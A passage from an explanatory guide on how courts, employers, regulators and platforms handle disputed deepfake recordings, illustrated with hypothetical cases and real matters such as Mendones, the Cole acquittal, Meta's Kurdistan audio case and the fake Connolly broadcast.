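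The second argument is weaker if it relies on judges spotting fakes by eye. Legal training gave no advantage in the study by Wang, Cerrone and Sevier described earlier, and few federal judges have had any practice yet. But judges have other advantages, since they can order a party to produce a phone, hear experts without a jury present, and spend a day on one exhibit.

Ed Cheng, another law professor, argues that no new rule is necessary. He expects that as fakes become common, jurors will stop trusting video just because it is video and will ask who is presenting it. Jurors already make mistakes about eyewitnesses, and courts mostly handle those with cross-examination, experts and occasional jury instructions. Capra replies that deepfakes could fool jurors for a long time before their expectations adjust, and that even afterwards, a general distrust of video would count equally against genuine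 and fake recordings. Capra's argument is stronger in Ruth's case, because she needs a decision about one video.

Others wanted more, including Delfino, who had proposed that judges, not juries, decide whether evidence is authentic. She says the committee dismissed this "out of hand", according to Law360's *Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*.

The draft is still some way from becoming law. In May 2026 the committee postponed the question until the fall, and Furman said a year's delay was reasonable to get the rule right. The Judicial Conference's *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026), issued in August, includes changes to Evidence Rules 104 and 902 but not draft Rule 901(c). The October 15 meeting in Boston was to consider whether the rule was needed at all, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration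 by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from LCJ, which represents defense lawyers and corporations. Five days later, Brinsa still described the text as an unapproved working draft. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence.

Capra calculated that a draft approved for comment in spring 2026 could take effect on December 1, 2028, at the earliest. Approval in spring 2027 would push that date to December 2029. Ruth's case would probably be over by then. Her lawyer can still show the judge the draft and ask her to follow its two steps, as Judge Singas did in her dissent, but the judge doesn't have to agree.

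### What federal judges have seen

The committee doubts the need for a rule partly because of a survey. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed all federal district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges and the judges of two specialist courts. Its memo, in the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, reports 931 responses, a 45% response rate. Fifteen judges had seen a party challenge a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake, 914 had not, and two did not answer.

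Ten of the 15 judges had seen one challenge in 2024 and 2025, one had seen two, and four had seen three or four. In total, the judges who replied had seen 24 to 28 challenges. Of the 13 district and magistrate judges in the group, nine had seen them only in civil cases, two only in criminal cases, and two in both.

These figures show that challenges are rare in federal court, but fakes could be more common, because judges cannot report the ones that nobody questioned. The survey did not cover state courts, which hear nearly all divorces, custody disputes and protective orders. Brinsa cites a Virginia state judge who called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

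The survey is more useful to Ruth for what it shows about getting a judge's attention. Of the 905 inexperienced judges who answered the question, 745, or 82%, would want something from the challenger before looking further. The researchers sorted 679 descriptions of that "something" by the least each judge would accept:

| What the judge would want first | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Some evidence, such as an affidavit or technical material | 283 | 42% |
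| A reasoned argument for suspecting a fake | 240 | 35% |
| It would depend on the case | 41 | 6% |
| Unsure | 36 | 5% |
| More information from the proponent | 26 | 4% |
| Expert evidence | 22 | 3% |
| Sworn testimony | 17 | 3% |
| Something else | 14 | 2% |

Only 3% of the judges would insist on an expert at the outset, which is encouraging for someone who can't afford one. An affidavit, a written statement under oath, costs little. When describing reasons that would interest them, 89 judges mentioned a visible or audible flaw in the recording, and 53 mentioned outside facts, such as proof that the person had never been to the place shown. The judges were describing how to start an inquiry, so meeting their standard may not be enough to win one.

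Judges who had faced a real challenge were less uniform. Eight had required an initial showing, including two who had asked for expert evidence, and nine had not. The total is 17 rather than 15 because the two judges who skipped the opening question answered this one. Of the judges without this experience, 55% supported amending the rules, compared with five of the 15 who had it. Fifteen judges are too few to establish that experience makes judges less keen on a new rule, but the difference gives the committee another reason to hesitate.

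### An indictment based on false evidence

One judge in the survey also mentioned *United States v. Hernandez*, a case in the federal court for western Texas that no search for court rulings on deepfakes would have found. An informant had given the government false audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. Prosecutors later asked the court to dismiss the case against that person but gave no reason on the docket. The informant pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice, and the details came out in open court at the sentencing hearing on January 21, 2026.

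Nobody has established that the informant used AI. The evidence could have been staged, edited by hand or presented with a false explanation. Brinsa adds that nothing in the public record suggests a forensic examination exposed the deception, so the case provides no evidence about whether detectors or examiners are effective.

It does reveal a gap in draft Rule 901(c). Federal prosecutors normally obtain an indictment from a grand jury, which hears no defense case. Most rules of evidence, including Rule 901, do not apply there, so the accused could not have objected to the recording at that stage under any version of the rule. If the informant used no generative AI, the draft would not have covered the evidence at trial either. Someone charged because of a fake should therefore take alibi records to the prosecutor immediately, as David Gherity's side did in Minnesota, instead of saving them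 for an admissibility hearing.

### A judge who noticed

In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California housing dispute, the plaintiffs submitted two videos of a witness named Geri Haas. Judge Victoria Kolakowski of Alameda County sensed on her own that something was wrong with one of them. The woman's face was fuzzy and her voice monotone, and every few seconds she twitched and repeated her expressions.

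The judge compared the two videos with a third exhibit, which showed the real Haas. The accent, rhythm, pauses, gestures and word choice were different, and in the suspect videos the mouth did not match the words. The metadata of one of the plaintiffs' videos listed an iPhone 6 as the camera, but their account required features that Apple introduced with the iPhone 15 or later. In pictures from a doorbell camera, the background was black and white but the man was in color.

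In 2025 Kolakowski found that the Haas videos were deepfakes and ended the plaintiffs' case as a punishment. That sanction is a serious deterrent. The buyer's lawyer, for example, might reconsider offering Ruth's video after learning how weak its history is.

Ruth can't count on a judge to do the same work for her. Capra describes the *Mendones* videos as among the worst deepfakes ever, and a current tool would leave fewer flaws. Kolakowski remained suspicious of other exhibits but wrote that she lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to test them. The comparison in *Mendones* was possible because a genuine recording of the same person was already in the case. An impersonated person can supply such a recording and point out exactly where the fake differs from it.

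### What Ruth would file

Before filing anything, Ruth's lawyer gets the buyer to state in writing who made the video, when, where and on what device. The buyer answers that her colleague filmed it on his phone in Chicago at 3:10 p.m. on March 3. He has since replaced the phone and has only a copy that went through a messaging app. Ruth then asks the judge to exclude the video, and attaches the following:

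1. Her own affidavit, in which she denies the conversation and says where she was. It is weak evidence, but it commits her under oath and would satisfy many of the surveyed judges as a start.
2. The airline's and the restaurant's records, each with a written certificate from the business. The certificates generally make it unnecessary for an employee to testify.
3. An affidavit from the Denver client, who places Ruth herself at the lunch, not just her card.
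4. The engineers' test report, which shows that the company discovered the defect on March 9.
5. A list of the gaps in the file's history: no phone, no native file, and no record of who held the copy for several weeks.
6. Evidence that points to generative AI in particular, such as a watermark or a short report from an examiner who has tested a detector on genuine and fake videos of Ruth.

The first four items would very probably persuade a reasonable person that the conversation did not happen as the video shows, but they don't show how somebody made the video. A judge might infer that AI was used because the video convincingly shows a woman who was 900 miles away, but a lookalike or older editing software could also explain it. The sixth item would provide evidence of how the video was made, and it is the only one likely to cost much. If Ruth can't afford it, she can argue that her alibi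 and the video's realism are enough to infer that AI was used, though no federal appeals court has applied the draft's wording to such an argument.

She also has to answer whatever the buyer files in reply. A plaintiff in Nevada pointed to a jolt in a casino's surveillance footage, but lost the argument after offering nothing to rebut sworn statements that the files were original.

Suppose the judge follows the draft's two steps. Ruth's alibi, allowing for a wrong date, raises the estimated probability that the video is fake from 20% to 82%. The buyer then calls the colleague as a witness. If he would always swear to a genuine video and would swear to a fake one half the time, his testimony has a ratio of 0.5 and lowers the estimate to 69%. The video is still more likely fake than authentic, so the judge excludes it.

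The old phone is the buyer's best hope of showing that the video is genuine. Lars Daniel, a digital forensics examiner whose article appears in the committee's materials, considers examining the source device the only consistently reliable way to authenticate disputed media. A genuine video would be in the phone's camera roll among thousands of other files, with a file name in sequence and matching entries in the phone's records. If an examiner found all this, the estimated probability that the video is fake could fall far below one half. Ruth should still ask for the phone. If she is innocent, the missing evidence on it is more likely to help her than hurt her, and the buyer would look worse for resisting the request than if she had never made it.

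Under Rule 901 as it stands, the judge would probably let the jury see the video even if Ruth made the same filing, but she should still make it. She can ask the judge to exclude the video under Rule 403, which applies when the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs the evidence's value. If the judge refuses, she has her witnesses and records ready for the jury.

Owen would be in a harder position if a party to a lawsuit offered his four-second clip as evidence. Under the current rule, a manager who knows his voice could authenticate it. Under the draft, Owen could point to the anonymous sender, the missing native file and the lack of a chain of custody, but a genuine leak is about as likely as a fake to have these features. A judge who considered only probabilities would therefore stay at 80% genuine and admit the clip, while one who followed the draft's note would ask for proof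 beyond a familiar voice, which the proponent of an anonymous clip might not have. The outcome for Owen could depend on whether a proponent can meet the higher standard simply because most recordings are genuine, which the draft does not settle.

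## Suing over the recording or prosecuting its maker

Suppose Ruth loses her job over the meeting-room video and sues the colleague who circulated it. In most US courts, she would have to prove that what the video shows is false. Before, she only had to give the judge reasons to exclude it from evidence. If a prosecutor charges the colleague instead, the state must prove the case, and to a much higher standard.

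### What a defamation claimant has to prove

Defamation is the usual claim against someone who spreads a damaging falsehood. Passing off a fake video as real can qualify, because viewers will believe that Ruth said those words. In the United States she would normally have to prove that she didn't. The Supreme Court put the burden of proving falsity on the claimant in *Philadelphia Newspapers v. Hepps* (1986), a case about news reporting on a matter of public concern. Many states apply that rule more widely, while others still require the defendant to prove truth in some private disputes.

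English law presumes that a defamatory statement is false, and a defendant who relies on truth has to prove it. The claimant must still show serious harm to their reputation and normally has to sue within a year.

The difference matters most when there is little evidence either way, as with Owen's four-second clip. In most US courts he would lose, because he can't show that the clip is more likely fake than genuine. In England, a defendant who doesn't know where the clip came from would have to prove that Owen said the words, with little evidence except the clip.

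In both countries, a claim over a fake recording can fail if the recording's damaging meaning is true. If Ruth had told her team by email to hide the defect, a fake video of her saying so might be close enough to the truth to defeat her claim. In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that altering a speaker's words does not make a quotation false for this purpose unless it materially changes their meaning. An alibi for March 3 would not rebut a colleague who says Ruth hid the defect on March 12, so she also needs evidence of what she did after the engineers found it.

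A US claimant must also prove fault. A private person generally has to show at least carelessness. A public official or public figure must show by "clear and convincing" evidence that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. The maker of a fake knows it is fake, but someone who forwarded it may have believed it was real. Evidence like the cloning account on Darien's phone in the Pikesville case is valuable because it can show that the recording is fake, who made it and that the maker knew it was fake.

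### How sure the court has to be

Courts don't attach percentages to the two higher standards below, so those figures are rough. The last column shows how strong the combined evidence would have to be for someone who initially thought there was a 20% chance the recording was fake.

| Standard | Where it applies | Rough probability | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely than not | Most civil issues | Above 50% | Above 4 |
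| Clear and convincing | Fault, if the claimant is a public figure | About 75% | About 12 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Every element of a crime | 95% or more | 76 or more |

Ruth's alibi, with its ratio of 18, would be enough in a civil case but not in a prosecution. If a detector tested on footage of her in meetings added an independent ratio of 16, the combined ratio would be 288, and the probability that the video is fake would be almost 99%. Even then, a jury that was only 70% sure the colleague had made or knowingly spread the video would have to acquit him.

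A civil case also helps her if the defendant refuses to answer questions about how he got the video. In the United States, a civil jury may often hold that silence against him, while a criminal jury may not.

### The acquittal of Jaxen Cole

The first prosecution under New Hampshire's deepfake law shows that the state may have to prove much more than that a recording is fake. The New Hampshire General Court's *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes*, in force since January 1, 2025, makes it a felony to knowingly create, distribute or present a deepfake of an identifiable person in order to embarrass, harass or defame them, or to cause certain other harms. It exempts satire and parody. If the fake leads to the impersonated person's arrest, the maker commits a second felony and must pay that person's defense costs.

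The Laconia Daily Sun reports that Jaxen Cole, a 21-year-old from Gilford known online for motorcycle stunts, faced two felony counts after his indictment on September 19, 2025. Prosecutors alleged that on Valentine's Day that year he posted body-camera video of Laconia police officer John Skehan with the officer's voice digitally changed. In the posted version, the officer asks why Cole took off toward Weirs Beach, then tells him he is "obviously the best" at what he does and praises his videos. The caption asked whether "this cop" would be Cole's valentine.

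The prosecutor, Alexander Smeaton, called the video an AI deepfake made to humiliate an officer "for likes on social media". The newspaper's pretrial coverage mentions no forensic test of the voice. But The Laconia Daily Sun later reported that the police had the original body-camera footage and declined to release it while the case was pending. Comparing that footage with the video could reveal changed words without any detector. Ruth can't do this because she has no original of the video she is disputing.

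Cole rejected a plea offer. His lawyer, Allison Ambrose, argued before the trial that the legislature had not meant the law to cover his conduct, which she called "clearly protected as satire or parody". Martin reports in *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges* that a jury found him not guilty in September 2026, 19 months after he posted the video.

A not-guilty verdict comes without reasons. The jurors may have accepted that the video was parody, or doubted that Cole meant to harm the officer, that he made the video, or that anyone had altered the voice. The verdict therefore does not establish that the officer said the words.

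*New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) connects the acquittal to the difficulty of proving that content is AI-generated. That difficulty may have played a part, but the law's definition of a deepfake requires digital alteration, not AI. AI matters mainly to a separate exemption for media that depend substantially on a human impersonator working without AI. The satire defense could have succeeded even if both sides agreed that AI had produced every word. The case is therefore weak evidence about how hard it is to prove that a recording is a deepfake.

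### Cases in which the fake was established

The prosecution of Steve Kramer over the Biden robocall more clearly failed for reasons other than doubt about the recording. *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (Ramer, 2025) reports that he was charged with voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. Kramer admitted arranging the calls and nobody disputed that the voice was fake, so the trial did not test any method of proving that a recording is fake.

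The judge in *Mendones*, the California housing case, did have to decide whether videos were fake. She did not need a detector because she could rely on the videos' visible flaws, a genuine recording of the witness, and metadata that contradicted the plaintiffs' account. But the case was civil, so she did not have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt, and she was ruling against the people who had offered the videos, so she did not have to find an unknown maker.

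Ruth could build her case the same way. If she can also find the film that supplied the body and the room, she may not need an expert to interpret the match.

### Getting an expert's opinion admitted

If Ruth does need an expert, the judge applies Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence to decide whether the jury hears the testimony. The party offering the expert has to persuade the judge that the testimony more likely than not meets the rule's four requirements. An expert who would call the video fake therefore has to meet a higher standard than the video itself does under Rule 901.

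In applying the rule, judges often consider factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), including whether anyone can test the method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, and how often it errs. For a deepfake detector, the four requirements might work out as follows:

| Rule 702 requirement | What an expert should bring |
|---|---|
| The testimony will help the jury | The shares of fakes and of genuine recordings that the detector flags, not just its score |
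| It rests on sufficient facts or data | The best available copy, and tests on recordings of similar length and quality |
| The methods are reliable | Independent error rates, a threshold fixed in advance, and software the other side can test |
| The expert applied them reliably to this case | Results for genuine and fake recordings of the same person, and a list of every detector tried |

The ratio of 8 from the invented test of Owen's detector is uncertain because the test included only 50 genuine clips. The detector wrongly flagged 5 of them, so its true false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. Even if the measured rate of catching fakes is exactly right, the ratio could be as low as 3.6 or as high as 24, and the estimated probability that the recording is fake could be anywhere from 48% to 86%. A ratio of 8 appears to be enough for a civil case, but Owen would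 lose at 48%. An expert who reports only the 8 therefore invites a difficult cross-examination. Testing 500 genuine clips, if Owen has that many, would narrow the range considerably.

Some state courts ask instead whether specialists generally accept a method, a standard named after *Frye v. United States* (1923). Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial* describes a 2024 case in which the defense offered video that an AI program had enlarged and sharpened. The state's expert, a certified forensic video analyst, said the tools made accepted forensic analysis of the video impossible, and the court rejected the video. Someone offering a deepfake detector's result in such a court would also have to show that specialists generally accept the method. The opponent could quote the York researchers who wrote that forensic laboratories lack robust processes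 for detecting deepfakes. An examiner who relies on file structure or a frame-by-frame match with older footage would probably have less trouble, because those methods have been established for longer.

Draft Rule 707 would have required machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to meet the same four requirements that Rule 702 sets for an expert witness, except for the output of simple scientific instruments. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published the draft for comment in August 2025 and declined to advance it in May 2026, so it is not in force. It would have covered a printout of a detector's score. It would not have helped Ruth against the meeting-room video, because her opponent presents that as an ordinary recording, not as the output of AI. Draft Rule 901(c) addresses that problem.

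Without Rule 707, a party could try to introduce the printout by showing under Rule 901 that the software produces accurate results. The other side could object that an ordinary witness cannot give an opinion that depends on technical knowledge. Ruth should therefore assume she needs someone qualified to explain any score she wants the jury to consider.

### Employers

An employer can act on evidence that no court has tested, though some workers in the United States have more protection. Union contracts commonly require "just cause", and an arbitrator can review the decision. *Cleveland Board of Education v. Loudermill* (1985) generally requires public employers to give employees with legally protected jobs notice of the accusation and a chance to respond before dismissing them.

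In Britain, an employment tribunal reviewing a dismissal for misconduct asks whether the employer genuinely believed in the misconduct, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation. It does not decide whether the employee did it. A dismissal over a fake recording can therefore be legally fair, and a forensic report that arrives six months later may not change that. During the investigation, Ruth should write to the investigator with her travel records, the client's name and a request for the original file. If the employer then dismisses her without calling the client, she can argue that the investigation was not reasonable, which is much easier to prove than that the recording is fake.

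An employer who is unsure can put the employee on paid leave instead of dismissing her. A few weeks would usually be long enough to check an airline record and ask the colleague for his phone. Leave can still damage a reputation, as Eiswert found, so the employer should put in writing that it is not a finding against her.

### Regulators, and a fake call in Florida

Regulators can sometimes act before the courts. The FCC fined Kramer in September 2024, nine months before his acquittal, NHPR reports. The FCC only had to establish that he had broken the caller ID rules, so his argument about whether the primary was a real election was no defense to the fine.

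Standards of proof vary more among professional regulators. British tribunals for doctors and solicitors decide whether an alleged fact is more likely than not to be true, and the doctors' tribunals can suspend a doctor during an investigation. Many US states require clear and convincing evidence to discipline a lawyer. Florida requires it to discipline judges too, although probable cause is enough to charge them.

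One Florida case was brought against someone who shared a fake recording rather than the person who made it. The Florida Judicial Qualifications Commission's *Notice of Formal Charges* (2025) accuses Lauren Peffer, a Broward County judge, of using a fabricated recording in her 2024 election campaign. While seeking a newspaper's endorsement, she cited an e-book by a former court employee as evidence of an "image crisis" in the state's judiciary. When the South Florida Sun Sentinel questioned this, she sent a link to a supposed 18-minute phone call between two Florida Supreme Court justices and Lisa Munyon, the chief judge of the Ninth Judicial Circuit.

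All three judges said the recording was fake, according to eDiscovery Today (2025). The notice describes it as probably made with computer manipulation or generative AI. It describes the voices as similar to the real ones, but the tone and much of the content as "objectively unrealistic". In one passage, the supposed Munyon tells the justices that her predecessor would like to be buried under the Lincoln Memorial in a solid gold coffin. Legal experts had already said in July 2024 that the conversation should have raised suspicion immediately, according to Florida Politics' *Broward Judge faces charges for sharing deepfake recording, unread e-book during campaign*.

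The notice cites no forensic examination and does not identify who made the recording. Its case for fabrication rests on the recording's content, and Peffer's admissions made a fuller case unnecessary. According to the commission, she admitted that she had not read the book, listened to the whole recording or done anything to check it, and she now recognized that the recording was obviously not legitimate. In *Answer to Formal Charges*, Peffer denied having a "win at all costs" attitude and described herself as a first-time candidate.

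Abusive Discretion, a website that follows judicial discipline, reports that the commission had reduced the case to a single charge by August 2025. On February 27, 2026, a hearing panel found that the judge had violated a rule on the dignity and integrity of judicial office. The panel recommended a 30-day suspension, a public reprimand and a $10,000 fine, according to both Abusive Discretion and Arnold (2026), *Fla. Judge Faces Possible Suspension Over Bogus Recording*. The Florida Supreme Court makes the final decision.

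The impersonated judges did not have to sue anyone or trace the recording for this to happen. Ruth could file a similar complaint, usually for free, if her colleague held a professional license, but a regulator has no power over someone outside its profession. The process may also be slow. The panel made its recommendation about 20 months after Peffer shared the link, slightly longer than the time between Cole's post and his acquittal.

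The words in the Florida recording are strong evidence that it is fake, because a chief judge is very unlikely to have said them. The words in Owen's clip help him much less, because a tired employee might really say "Just sign it. The auditors never read these." A forger who wanted to get Owen dismissed would have chosen them for that reason.

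## Getting a platform to label or remove the recording

If somebody posts the meeting-room video of Ruth on YouTube and Facebook, she can report it for free, and a successful report can stop it from spreading within hours. But her report could succeed on grounds of likeness or impersonation without establishing that the recording is fake.

Before reporting anything, she should save the video, its web address, the account name and the time of posting. She may not be able to get them after the platform removes the video, and she would need them for a subpoena.

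### What the platforms' rules cover

The main platforms all have rules about AI-made media. *Are Tech Companies Meeting Obligations to Protect Elections?* (O'Brien and Culloty, 2026) compares these rules.

| Platform | What the AI rule covers | What can happen to the post |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Realistic AI content that the uploader has not disclosed | A label, or removal for repeated failures to disclose |
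| Facebook and Instagram | Realistic altered media likely to deceive the public on a matter of public importance | A label |
| TikTok | Unlabeled realistic AI media, and AI media that misleads on public matters or harms individuals | Removal, restriction or a label |
| LinkedIn | Media showing a person saying or doing something they did not, without clear disclosure | Reduced visibility, a label or removal |

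LinkedIn's rule fits Ruth's complaint most closely. Meta's rule for Facebook and Instagram is the least useful to her, because a sales director's remark in a meeting is unlikely to count as a matter of public importance. On those platforms, she would do better to report the post as impersonation, since Meta says it bans content that "impersonates or falsely represents people", according to The Irish Times (2025).

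An uploader can often comply with these rules by disclosing that the video is AI-made, and the video may then stay online. Ruth might prefer that to removal. Almost nobody would describe a genuine recording as AI-made, so the uploader's disclosure would be strong evidence to show her employer.

### YouTube's likeness detection

People could already ask YouTube to remove AI fakes of their face or voice through its privacy complaint process, as a YouTube executive told Axios' *YouTube expands likeness detection to all creators* (2025). They had to find the videos themselves, however. Likeness detection does part of the searching for them. YouTube describes the steps in its help pages:

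1. Ruth opens YouTube Studio, the site for managing a channel, and agrees to let YouTube use her biometric data.
2. She submits a government-issued ID and a short video of her face. Verification can take up to five days.
3. YouTube scans each newly uploaded video once and compares the faces in it with hers.
4. She reviews the matches. For each one she can request removal over her likeness, request removal over copyright, or archive the match, which leaves the video online.
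5. If she makes a likeness request, YouTube's staff may see a still from her verification video so that they can identify her. They consider several factors, including whether the video is parody or satire, and email her the outcome.

YouTube extended the tool to more creators in October 2025, to politicians and journalists in March 2026, and then to Hollywood celebrities, according to Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes*. In May 2026 it began opening the tool to everyone aged 18 or over, though it is unavailable in some countries. The scan covers only new uploads, according to PPC Land, so Ruth herself would have to find any video posted before she enrolled.

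At the time of the May expansion, the tool matched only faces, although YouTube said it was working on voices. If somebody posted Owen's clip, he would have to find it himself and file an ordinary privacy complaint.

Ruth's ID confirms who she is, and the face match shows that the woman in the video looks like her. Neither helps to show that the video is fake, because a genuine video would match her face too. YouTube's staff still have to judge whether AI altered it, and the published steps don't include submitting evidence such as a boarding record. Ruth should mention hers anyway if the form has space for comments.

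The matches can include genuine footage, which YouTube will not remove under its privacy rules. Someone who regrets a real interview can file a copyright request only if they own the footage, and the person filmed usually doesn't. Ruth has the same problem with her colleague's video, but if it is a face swap made from a training film, the film's owner could file the request.

Parody can also stay online even if everything in it is false. YouTube's decision is therefore weak evidence for an employer trying to judge whether a video is fake. Suppose YouTube removes 60% of the fakes that people complain about and 20% of the genuine videos whose subjects call them fake. An employer who initially thought there was a 20% chance that the video was fake would then raise that estimate to 43% if YouTube removed it, and lower it to 11% if YouTube refused. Evidence that Ruth was in Denver would change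 the estimate much more than either decision.

### Meta and the Kurdistan recording

Meta has used face matching since 2024 against scam advertisements that show public figures' faces, a narrower use than YouTube's. For other deceptive media, it relies largely on labels. It described three of these labels to the Oversight Board, a body Meta created to review its decisions, in the case *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan*.

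Meta adds an "AI Info" label when the uploader discloses AI use or when its software finds a marker, such as a Content Credential, that an AI tool left in the file. At the time of the case, the software could find these markers only in still images. With a "High Risk" label, Meta warns users that somebody may have used digital tools to fake or doctor the post. With a "High Risk AI" label, it tells them that somebody did so using AI. None of these labels reduces how often Meta's systems recommend the post.

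The case began in October 2024, less than two weeks before Iraqi Kurdistan's parliamentary elections. A media outlet with about four million Facebook followers posted a two-minute recording. In the caption, the outlet said the recording showed the brothers Bafel and Qubad Talabani, of the Patriotic Union of Kurdistan (PUK), planning to rig the vote. The outlet was affiliated with the PUK's main rival, the Kurdistan Democratic Party.

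One user reported the post that day, and Meta closed the report automatically. A separate system flagged the post as likely to go viral, but Meta dropped it from review because it was not spreading fast enough. Meta also closed a second user's report, then rejected that user's appeal based on a software score. The post received about 200,000 views, apparently without anyone at Meta listening to the recording.

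The second user then appealed to the Board. A day later, Meta's election team found the same audio in three other posts, which had more than 1.5 million views in total. Meta consulted a news outlet from outside the region and one of the civil society groups that advise it. They pointed to stilted conversation, disjointed background sound and AI detector scores. Meta put the "High Risk" label on the three posts but not on the one the users had reported.

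The PUK dismissed the recording as a fabrication, and Bafel Talabani said somebody had made it with "a $10 program", according to *AI Misuse*, an article from the party's own outlet, PUKMedia. The article reports that Tech4Peace, a fact-checking group, also judged the recording AI-generated.

This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, given how often listeners and detectors erred in the tests described earlier. Disjointed background sound could also come from splicing. Meta was therefore right to choose the more cautious "High Risk" label.

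The Board ruled that Meta should have labeled the reported post too. The recording concerned an election, could easily deceive voters so close to polling day, and showed reliable signs that it was digitally created. The Board preferred a label to removal because a label informs people while restricting speech less. It did not decide whether anyone had planned to rig the vote.

Meta argued that labeling every copy automatically would mislabel posts that debunked the recording. The Board saw no evidence for this, and thought that labeling only some copies could make the others look trustworthy. It called Meta's failure to label them all "incoherent and unjustifiable". It also objected that the label was not available in Sorani Kurdish, the language of the recording's subtitles, even though Facebook was.

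None of this came in time for the voters. The Board selected the case on February 27, 2025, four months after the October 20, 2024 election, according to Meta's *Alleged Audio Call to Rig Elections in Iraqi Kurdistan* (2025). The Board also chooses which appeals it hears, so Ruth can't count on it. She can learn from the case to separately report each copy she finds and to point out any copy that Meta has already labeled.

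### The fake Connolly broadcast

Platforms act faster when a fake imitates a national broadcaster. On October 21, 2025, three days before Ireland's presidential election, an account called RTÉ News AI posted a fake bulletin imitating RTÉ, the national broadcaster. An AI version of a real newsreader announced that Catherine Connolly, who was leading the polls, had withdrawn. An AI version of Connolly confirmed it "with great regret", and a fake correspondent said the election was canceled.

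The Irish Times reports that the video stayed on Facebook for almost 12 hours and drew nearly 30,000 views. It says Meta took down the account on Wednesday, October 22, after a call from another newspaper. But RTÉ's *AI-generated deepfake videos target presidential election* puts the removal on Tuesday, and Irish Examiner's *'Malicious deepfake'* says the removal followed concerns from the Electoral Commission.

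The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Irish Presidential Election 2025* (2025) reports that the video carried an AI label on YouTube but not on Facebook. RTÉ reports that the YouTube channel was still active on Wednesday morning and that some of its other videos had been up for more than a month. YouTube later terminated the channel.

The head of the Electoral Commission, Art O'Leary, told a parliamentary committee that his office had caught the video "within minutes of it appearing online" (RTÉ's *Tackling AI deepfakes like 'whack-a-mole'*). If so, the authorities knew about it for most of the 12 hours. The head of Ireland's media regulator told the same hearing that its role was to assess whether the platforms had acted properly, not to ask for the video's removal.

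Both companies cited impersonation as their reason. YouTube told RTÉ that its rules prohibit "channel impersonation", so an account posing as a broadcaster breaks them even when its news is true. Ruth could not rely on that rule if her colleague posted the video under his own name. Connolly could also disprove the video by continuing to campaign.

Catherine Connolly complained to the Electoral Commission about a deepfake video of her, but a Dublin intellectual property lawyer said that meaningful legal action over such videos was "a challenge" under Irish law, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Connolly deepfake ‘highlights gap in law’* (2025).

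### How often platforms act

An unusually detailed audit from the same election comes from O'Brien and Culloty of EDMO Ireland, part of an EU-backed network that studies disinformation. During the campaign, EDMO Ireland used a special channel to report 177 posts and accounts to platforms. These included 26 items of AI-generated election content, and a trained analyst had examined each one before it was reported.

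| Platform | AI items reported | Acted on |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 9 | 8 |
| TikTok | 10 | 5 |
| Instagram | 3 | 0 |
| Facebook | 2 | 0 |
| LinkedIn | 2 | 0 |

When YouTube acted, it usually added a label, which does not stay with the video if somebody downloads and reposts it elsewhere. TikTok removed some videos from one account but left up others that were just as clearly AI-made. Meta left up four items that showed AI impersonations of real people, which it had said it does not allow. Across all types of content, the average response took about 6 hours at TikTok, 8 at Meta and 20 at LinkedIn.

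The numbers are too small to rank the platforms precisely, and not every item was a convincing impersonation. Ruth would probably get a worse response than EDMO Ireland did, because it had a direct line to each company and could meet its representatives to discuss the decisions, while she could only fill in a form.

Few AI posts carry a label. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue and a partner organization found 43 AI-made posts about the election, and only 14% were labeled. Some of the 43 were plainly jokes, such as a video of two candidates riding donkeys. In an unlabeled TikTok video with more than 4,500 views, an AI-generated Connolly said she was a Freemason and loved "money, the banks and Hamas". Viewers might take that as either crude satire or a smear, so moderators applying a satire exemption will sometimes misjudge such posts.

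### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

US law is much stricter about sexual images. The *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gives platforms 48 hours after a valid request to remove intimate images posted without the subject's consent. It also requires them to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing this on May 19, 2026.

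The law covers real images and what it calls digital forgeries, meaning realistic intimate images that somebody made or altered with software. A request has to contain:

- a physical or electronic signature
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that the image is not consensual, with any relevant details
- contact information

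The person doesn't have to say whether the image is real, let alone prove it, so they avoid arguing about authenticity while the image spreads.

According to the FTC guide for businesses, platforms should let people file a request without an account and give each request a tracking number. If a platform doesn't remove the material within 48 hours, the person can report the platform at TakeItDown.ftc.gov (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026). Penalties can reach $53,088 per violation. In May the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies whose "nudify" tools turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, because the companies appeared to offer victims no way to request removal.

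The law gives platforms good reason to remove an image before checking whether it is unlawful. They risk a penalty if they leave an unlawful image up, but they are not liable for removing a lawful one in good faith. The removal procedure also gives the person who posted the image no formal way to contest the decision. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, expects these incentives to encourage a "somewhat aggressive" approach to removal. There are no reliable figures yet on how often platforms wrongly remove images.

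Neither Ruth nor Owen can use this law, because her video shows a clothed woman in a meeting and his clip is only audio.

### Notices and appeals in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act covers a wider range of content but sets no 48-hour deadline. Anyone can notify a platform of content they consider illegal. The notice should give the exact web address, explain why the content is illegal, include the sender's name and email address, and confirm that the sender is acting in good faith. The platform must make a timely, careful decision and tell the sender the result.

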